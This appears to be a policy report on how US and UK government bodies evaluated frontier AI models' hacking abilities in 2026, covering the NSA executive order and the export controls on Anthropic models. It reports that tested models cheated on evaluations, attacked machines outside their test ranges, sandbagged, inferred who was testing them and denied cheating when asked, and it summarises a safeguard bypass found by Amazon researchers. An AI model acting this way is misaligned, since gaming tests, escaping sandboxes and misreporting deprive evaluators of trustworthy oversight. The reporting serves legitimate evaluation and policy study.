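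CAISI's duties include promoting American AI, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented its first DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to check its findings against other sources. CAISI chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, which made it harder to pick tests that favored American models, and UK AISI also found Chinese models behind in its own tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and UK AISI reached the same conclusion from its isolated challenges.

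CAISI published the two July reports after the administration stopped it from publishing assessments in June. The reports include scores for American models as a comparison. For instance, the report on GLM-5.2 gives CAISI's ExploitBench score for Mythos Preview.

### UK AISI and the Mythos models

UK AISI has published more about American models. By December 2025, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at them, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. This figure is an average of five runs, with up to 50 million tokens each.

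Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on that range's ordinary office computers, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

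In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Results published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Did not finish |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |

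Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent, and with six successes it is about 26 to 88 per cent. The two versions of Mythos Preview could be equally good at The Last Ones, although the later version's success at Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement. Both versions had the same name, so a government that tests a model before release needs to know whether the company will sell exactly that version.

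UK AISI's isolated challenges were by then too easy for the best models. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that models' time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. But only six challenges would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. So UK AISI could tell that the model had improved a great deal, but not where its limits were.

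### How soon free models catch up

Mythos Preview's scores raised the question of how long defenders had before anyone could download a similar model. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI warned that the estimate did not predict how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

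Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts that month, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. This was little more than three months after UK AISI had reported the first success by any model. Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best American models, reaching step 17 on average while they reached step 28.5, but an attacker with the weights can keep trying.

Open models may also be cheaper to run. UK AISI calculated that 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far than the other two. Open models' safeguards were little obstacle in CAISI's tests, where GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused to write an exploit when the request didn't state one.

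A security engineer might make the same request because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs repair. In July 2026, UK AISI used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. Useful biological knowledge can also be dangerous, but a software company can repair a flaw and block the attack on every machine that installs the repair. A high hacking score therefore partly measures how much defenders could gain from early access to the model.

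### When the scoring program is wrong

In November 2025, CAISI reported that it had searched its old test records for cheating and found that its scoring program had counted some cheating as success. GPT-5 had solved some Cybench challenges by finding the answers on the internet. On another test, models had to use a particular flaw to disable a server, and several disabled it by other means. In neither case had the models shown the skill being tested. Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's tests, but failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

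In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gave rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often. Some models looked up solutions online, and others attacked computers outside the exercise, including the one they were running on.

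An attempt to break out of a test can itself show hacking skill, even though it spoils the score. UK AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its results. Reading the records takes time, so hacking tests are slower than the automatic scoring suggests. Asking the models whether they cheated does not help much, because they did not reliably admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

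### Networks without defenders

Unlike a well-run company network, the ranges have nobody watching for intruders and no security software to block them, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The designers have also made sure that a route to full control exists. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how the model would do against strong defences. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that hacking tests should include active defenders.

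Defenders would reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose that each time Larch fails, the defenders have an even chance of noticing and locking it out for good. Larch then gets another try after only 35 per cent of its attempts, and its chance of at least one success in five attempts falls from 83 to about 46 per cent. A model that works quietly might therefore be more dangerous than one with a higher success rate, but evaluators cannot measure that difference on a range without alarms.

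Some features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. A wealthy attacker could use more than 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expects that Mythos Preview would do better with a larger budget. The institute is building ranges with monitoring and live responses to intruders. In a test that July, it let seven models use the internet, as a human attacker would, and ran them 122 times on two ranges.

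### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects its target is fake may deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may attack more freely because it expects no real harm. UK AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in a study published in December 2025.

Hiding a test from the model is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent confined to its research platform had worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. The institute had taken some precautions against this. A model that can learn this much from its surroundings could probably also tell that it is in a hacking test.

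Testers may also tell a model that its target is simulated. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models were told this but were connected to the real internet by mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that agents in UK AISI's July test acted against real people and organisations, and that researchers were unsure when one agent had understood this, or "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

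If Mythos Preview takes over a practice network by legitimate means, it has the skill to do so whether or not it believed the network was real. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable or unwilling to take over the network. Neither result shows whether the model would attack a real company on its own initiative, since testers told it to attack.

### What an intelligence agency can add

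CAISI and UK AISI can build a realistic company network, but an agency such as the NSA knows more about the networks that hostile states attack. Its specialists could design test networks with the same defences and judge whether a model would get past them unnoticed. They could also compare the model's results with what hostile states' hackers can already do.

Software flaws that an agency has kept secret would make a particularly good test. The agency could give a model the faulty software and see whether it found the flaw. The model could not copy the answer from the internet, and the testers would know what it had missed. If the model succeeded, the agency would learn that others with access to the model might find the flaw too. But the test would have to be classified, because its records would reveal the flaw.

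The NSA both uses software flaws to spy and protects American networks from them, so it may want to leave a flaw unrepaired that a water utility would want fixed. Secrecy also makes mistakes in testing harder to find. When CAISI discovered that models had fooled its scoring programs, it published examples that other testers could learn from, which would be much harder to do with a classified test.

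## April to June 2026: Mythos and the order that gave the judgement to the NSA

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order that made the Director of the NSA responsible for judging which models were good enough at hacking to need early government attention. The Commerce Department, whose testing unit CAISI had been the companies' main contact, kept only an advisory role.

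### Who could use Mythos

Before the limited release, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government on how the model could help attackers and defenders, according to the Miami Herald. It then gave access to about 40 organisations, 12 of which it named. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was among the unnamed organisations. Two days after that report, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described very uneven access within the government.

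| Organisation | Position in late April 2026 |
|---|---|
| NSA | Using Mythos Preview, for purposes that Axios could not establish |
| CAISI | Reportedly testing it |
| CISA | Briefed on it, but without access |
| Treasury | Negotiating for access |
| Britain's counterparts to the NSA | Access through UK AISI |

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had moved in February to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security while one of its own agencies was using the newest one.

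CISA's position mattered more for defence, because banks and power companies look to it for warnings about attacks. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether the cuts explained the delay. CISA got access in June, but Defense One (2026) reported that federal technology officials had complained privately that the White House had not adequately briefed them on how to use the model. By July, CISA was using Mythos to search government software for flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

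### Commerce against the security officials

The Trump administration had spent its first year removing rules on AI, but Mythos changed the minds of several senior officials. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. Fortune (2026) reported that by early May the administration was considering an executive order to set up a group of officials and companies that would examine how to evaluate models before release.

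Officials disagreed about who should evaluate models like Mythos. Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, and national security officials argued that intelligence agencies should examine such models instead of a civilian standards body. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, proposed an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, Lawfare reported. Commerce officials resisted, and one person familiar with the dispute called it a "knife fight", according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku.

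CAISI announced its newest testing agreements on 5 May but was soon told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order, according to a source in Axios's *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

### From 90 days to 30

An early draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives but called off the ceremony a few hours before. He had just spoken to Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who advised him on AI. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

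The draft already ruled out compulsory licensing, but Sacks worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory later, Tech Policy Press reported. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross opposed him and regarded Mythos as a national security emergency. Trump signed the order, with a 30-day limit, on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing it.

The shorter period matters commercially. If open models are only four months behind at hacking, which is the low end of UK AISI's estimate, a developer that held a model back for 90 days could lose most of its lead over them.

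It gives testers less time. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from staff of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One of them, Theo Bearman, points out that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies give them. Thirty days is long enough to run many automated hacking tests but too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks. Ninety days might just have been enough for a trial that was ready to start.

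### Executive Order 14409

The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 1 sets out the policy of working with companies to protect computer systems without "overly burdensome regulation". In Section 2, on defence, Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue instructions for protecting civilian agencies' networks and to help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. These tools could include the most capable models where appropriate.

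Section 2(d) creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the repairs. Without coordination, dozens of organisations could scan the same widely used program and each report the same flaw to its developers. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

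The choice of the Treasury puzzled some people in the industry, because CISA and NIST usually handle software flaws. One source asked Axios what the department's "substantive expertise" was. The Treasury does have close ties to banks, which are obvious targets, and Bessent had pushed for action. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the department had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Later in June, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough.

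Section 3 covers the assessment of models. The table shows who has which part in it, along with the clearinghouse.

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA | 2 July |
| Classified test of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National cyber director, the President's science adviser, Commerce through NIST | 1 August |
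| Threshold for a "covered frontier model" | NSA Director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA's director, others from the Defense Department as appropriate | 1 August |
| Voluntary arrangement with developers | Treasury, NSA, CISA | The same officials as for the classified test | 1 August |

Commerce therefore has a say in designing the system, but the NSA Director does not have to consult it about the threshold. Trump did not name CAISI, BIS or the Energy Department in the order, although the responsible agencies may bring in others "as appropriate".

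A covered frontier model is one whose hacking ability passes the threshold, but the public text gives no number or further definition for it. The Director's role is also somewhat unclear. The agencies are to determine a threshold, and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the Director, which literally means that the Director chooses the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean that the Director also decides which models pass it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

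### How a developer would use the arrangement

Suppose the makers of Larch, the hypothetical model that is good at attacking water pumps, want to take part. They ask the government whether Larch is a covered frontier model, and the NSA compares its performance with the secret threshold. If Larch passes the threshold, its makers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they send the model to trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. These partners, such as the company that writes the pump software, receive a covered model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

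The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a period before public release. The partners may get the model well before the public does. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. If the NSA took three weeks to classify Larch, the government used its full 30 days, and the trusted partners then had the model for 60 days, the public would get Larch 111 days after its makers first applied. The makers could still release it sooner, because the arrangement is voluntary.

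A developer might also never plan to release its best model. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended that the NSA examine models used only inside companies, because companies often run their most capable systems internally long before releasing them to the public. The order lets developers ask about models under development, but the access period depends on a planned release to partners.

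### A disclaimer with limits

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory system of licences, permits or advance approval for AI models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that section 3 nevertheless creates much of what a compulsory system would need. Once the NSA has a test, a threshold and a procedure for receiving models, a later president or Congress could make participation mandatory with a fairly small change.

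The disclaimer also applies only to the powers that section 3 creates. It does not limit powers under other laws, including BIS's power to require export licences. The Commerce Department used that power against two Anthropic models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. Companies deciding whether to volunteer a model had to consider both the order and export controls.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 contains the usual legal terms, including a statement that the order gives nobody a right to sue the government over it.

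### Memorandum 11 and the end of the 2024 plan

Trump signed a second document on 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It mainly concerns AI that the military and intelligence agencies buy and use. They must get the most advanced models quickly, from several suppliers, and ensure that no company can switch off or alter a system they depend on without the government's approval. That last condition was fairly clearly a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

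In Memorandum 11, Trump also rescinded Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, ending the division of testing work that Biden had set out. Biden's memorandum had stayed in force for more than 16 months of Trump's second term. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the old memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". EPIC, a privacy organisation, objected that the replacement gives agencies little guidance on protecting civil liberties.

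Memorandum 11 contains no equivalent list of who tests for which danger. Biden had addressed his memorandum to the Secretaries of Commerce and of Health and Human Services, among others, and Trump addressed his to neither. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence gained several tasks, most of them due by 3 October 2026:

- The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.
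- Together with the Defense and Energy Departments, they were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and distillation. These could include joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff.
- The Director of National Intelligence was to give priority to collecting and analysing information on threatening foreign AI, with no deadline.

Testing whether a model is reliable enough for an army is different from testing whether it would help a terrorist, because a reliable model could still be dangerous in the wrong hands. Biden's plan covered testing for misuse in both weapons and hacking. The public text of Memorandum 11 covers testing for reliability, and the order covers testing for misuse only in hacking.

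### Who leads on CBRN weapons?

Responsibility for these assessments now depends on the type of weapon and whether the test involves secrets. As far as public documents show, no single body is responsible for all of them.

CAISI has the clearest mandate for biological and chemical weapons. Its published duties still include leading unclassified evaluations of these risks. Those duties come from the Commerce Secretary's 2025 instructions, so the repeal of Biden's memorandum did not remove them. The AI Action Plan also gave CAISI this role, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains. NIST does not list nuclear weapons among its examples of the risks CAISI evaluates.

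The NNSA still has the knowledge and secure facilities needed to test AI models for nuclear risks. But Biden's 2023 order and 2024 memorandum, which required the Energy Department to do this work, are no longer in force, and neither of Trump's June documents replaces those instructions. The NNSA could continue under its general powers or through agreements with companies. Memorandum 11 called for a classified annex by 3 September, which might assign nuclear or other CBRN tests to particular agencies.

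Classified biological and chemical tests have no publicly named leader either. The people who might have coordinated them had largely left the government. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), an August article from the Washington Post, reports that the White House biosecurity team had up to 30 people under Biden. According to former officials, at times under Trump nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The administration also broke up units for biological threats at Homeland Security and in the office of the Director of National Intelligence.

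The White House told the newspaper that its commitment to biological safety was "clear and ongoing". There were some signs of renewed activity. OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and the White House was reportedly starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official.

There is a reasonable case for starting with hacking, because Mythos had made the threat immediate and even a few weeks of early access can help software companies repair flaws. Early access to a model that can explain how to make a pathogen does not allow a similarly quick fix.

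But if the government selects models only by their hacking ability, it may not look closely at a model that is dangerous in another way. If Larch had been brilliant at virology and mediocre at hacking, it would not have been a covered frontier model. Its makers could still have offered it to CAISI, but the order would have given them no reason to. Bearman recommended also considering a model's ability to help with CBRN weapons and to automate AI research when deciding which models to cover.

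### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources. Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, which came as officials grew more worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

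Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out Trump's AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort". CAISI could still test models and share its results within the government, and two sources quoted by Transformer said it continued to do so.

The worry about misuse justifies withholding some details, because a report on exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same. An overall score is much less useful to an attacker, and UK AISI had published several for Mythos Preview in April and May without revealing its attack methods.

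Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter sent on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and did not oppose its new role, but he asked the administration to let the agency work with CAISI and to let CAISI publish where possible.

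CAISI still published reports on Chinese models in July, despite the halt. One of them, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. CAISI had already published little about American models, so the June instruction mostly removed the prospect of future reports on them. It came just as the government was setting up a second testing system whose methods were also secret.

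### The case for the NSA

The NSA's staff break into foreign networks and defend American ones, so they can judge better than most people whether a model's attack would work outside a practice network. If Larch rediscovers a technique that Russian hackers have used for years, the NSA can recognise it, while a civilian tester might report it as a major new danger. The agency also had early experience with Mythos.

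Secrecy also has benefits, because it allows tests with unpublished software flaws and makes the results harder for developers to manipulate. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them without making it less capable of real attacks.

The order also avoids the earlier split between BIS's authority and CAISI's expertise, because the NSA Director can act on the findings of the agency's own experts without first persuading another department.

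KQ2, a Missouri television station, reported that officials also defend the wider division of work among the cyber director, Commerce, the Treasury and the Pentagon on the grounds that AI affects so many industries.

### The case against

These arguments support letting the NSA run classified tests, which Biden had already asked it to do, more strongly than they support giving its Director the final decision on the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists objects that one office both sets the standard and judges whether models meet it, and that no outside experts can catch its mistakes. If Larch scored just below the threshold, the NSA could lower it or leave it alone without the public knowing there had been a choice.

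Mistakes are likely in a new testing system. If the NSA's scoring program counted cheating as success, as CAISI's once did, a weak model might end up on the list. A faulty connection that stopped a dangerous model from using its tools could keep that model off the list. Software companies would then lose their early access without knowing why.

The NSA could keep its tasks and software flaws classified while telling developers roughly how capable a model must be to count as covered, just as examiners hide the questions before an exam but publish the pass mark and the results. The order allows the NSA to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Few employees at AI companies have security clearances, so without such information most of them could not tell whether the model they were training was likely to be covered.

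The agency's spying raises a different concern. Early access to a model like Mythos could help the NSA find many more flaws to exploit, and it would know about them before the companies that could repair them. The order allows conditions on how the government uses a developer's model, so the voluntary arrangement could forbid this use. The order itself does not require the NSA to pass flaws to the Treasury's clearinghouse. Foreign customers might also trust an American model less if they knew a spy agency had examined it first.

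Developers' files would be valuable to other countries' spies as well. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting details of unreleased models in federal systems could attract attackers. The NSA is probably better at protecting this material than BIS, whose networks did badly in the Inspector General's simulated attack, but the NSA would also hold more of it.

The Director must consult other officials before setting the threshold, and CISA's director has a reason to speak up for hospitals and utilities that want flaws fixed. But all these officials work for the same President, and the order does not require any of them to publish a disagreement.

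## June 2026: export controls take two Anthropic models off the market

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, after the company added a new safeguard and promised to work more closely with the government. The United States had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

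### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Fable 5 was available to the public, and its classifiers blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to some members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair software flaws.

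Officials were able to examine Fable before its public release. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

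Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

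The government and Anthropic describe 12 June differently. A government official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

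Lutnick required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, including deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries, so the order mainly affected people in allied countries, foreigners in the United States without permanent residence, and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic might have needed some of those employees to repair the safeguards. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not quickly tell them apart from other users.

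### A private letter with two legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. They usually concern specific customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and public rules often follow. No previous letter had covered every foreign national.

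Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, including a section of the 2018 export control law that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

Four members of the House questioned whether Lutnick had used it properly. In a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), they asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires for identifying an emerging technology. The head of BIS later testified that no interagency review had taken place, so the order was vulnerable in court if that process also applies to interim controls.

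It is also unclear whether an AI model is a "technology" under this law, which defines the word as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Plans for a centrifuge qualify because an engineer needs them to build it. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not say what item Fable or Mythos was necessary for. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that a model's replies could count as technology if they helped someone make or use hacking tools that the regulations already cover. But according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular replies.

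The other ground is a military intelligence regulation, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will obtain an item. Mayer Brown finds some factual support for this risk in public reports of the models' hacking abilities. But the regulation covers only particular countries, and Lutnick applied it worldwide. Commerce could argue that only a worldwide requirement would work, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Canada. The same argument could justify restricting almost any useful online service, and Lutnick did not say which military intelligence uses he feared.

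Both grounds also hold only if using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. BIS took the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. The House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

The Harvard Law Review essay also compares a chatbot's replies to object code, which a computer produces from a programmer's source code and which people can hardly read. The rules on deemed exports cover only source code, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct it from object code. The essay argues that it would therefore be odd to treat a chatbot's replies more strictly just because someone might use a vast number of them to train a rival model.

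Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought the rules best fitted a model's weights, but controlling the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not ordinary users. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce withdrew it a week later.

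### The earlier dispute over Mythos

Officials were worried about who was using Anthropic's models before Amazon tested Fable. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* says that Anthropic announced on 2 June that 150 more organisations were joining Project Glasswing. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan take these details from the Washington Post, which also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

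A source close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Some news reports identified the telecommunications company as SK Telecom, which denied any links to China.

In some ways, this dispute explains the order better than the Amazon report does. Users of Mythos 5 did not need a jailbreak to get help with hacking, so the main question was whether Anthropic had chosen its partners well. BIS is used to similar questions, such as whether a buyer might pass goods to a hostile state. The dispute would also explain why Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence and why he later released Mythos 5, the less protected model, before Fable 5. But the deadline and the order came immediately after the calls about Fable, and officials mostly defended the order by pointing to the jailbreak.

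### Who assessed the risk?

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, was asked about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. He would not confirm whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of letting the model spread and "wasn't based on a phone call."

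When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. He confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required. Is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Lutnick could therefore restrict a product with hundreds of millions of users without formally consulting those departments.

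Lutnick cited BIS's own "evaluation of the diversion risks" when he withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His statement and Kessler's testimony are compatible if CAISI judged what the models could do and BIS judged who might get hold of them, but neither man described dividing the work this way.

News reports and Anthropic's own posts give a fuller picture of who was involved.

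| Body | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Seems to have tested one of the models; its director was reportedly briefed on what it could do | Its director joined the technical talks; its staff tested Fable's old and new safeguards |
| NSA | Reportedly pressed for export controls and was consulted on Amazon's findings | Took part in the technical talks |
| BIS | Its head joined the discussions about the order | Evaluated the risk of diversion, according to Lutnick |
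| UK AISI | Helped test Fable's safeguards | No role mentioned |

An official said the administration consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Officials thought they had "proof" of a national security problem and were "unmoved" by the arguments of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to IAPP's summary of the same reporting in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. It is not public what the NSA concluded or whether it had time to test the method itself.

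Transformer describes CAISI's role as peripheral. It attributes the order to a struggle for influence among Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Trump's adviser David Sacks and several business leaders, in which Lutnick mattered less. Kessler, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and several White House aides also took part. Trump approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, three days after the models went offline.

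More specialists joined during the negotiations. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Commerce staff led the technical talks and that Cairncross, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA took part. One source was surprised by how many agencies were involved in a single technical issue.

The four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order and to identify the officials, contractors and outside experts who had helped prepare them. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had evaluated them all by the same standard. Lutnick had until 26 June to reply. On 3 August, five senators sent a letter asking again which agencies and officials were responsible for evaluating model risk (U.S.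 Senate, 2026).

### What Amazon's test showed

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used publicly known flaws and programs to which they had deliberately added flaws, and that they had found no new weaknesses in real software.

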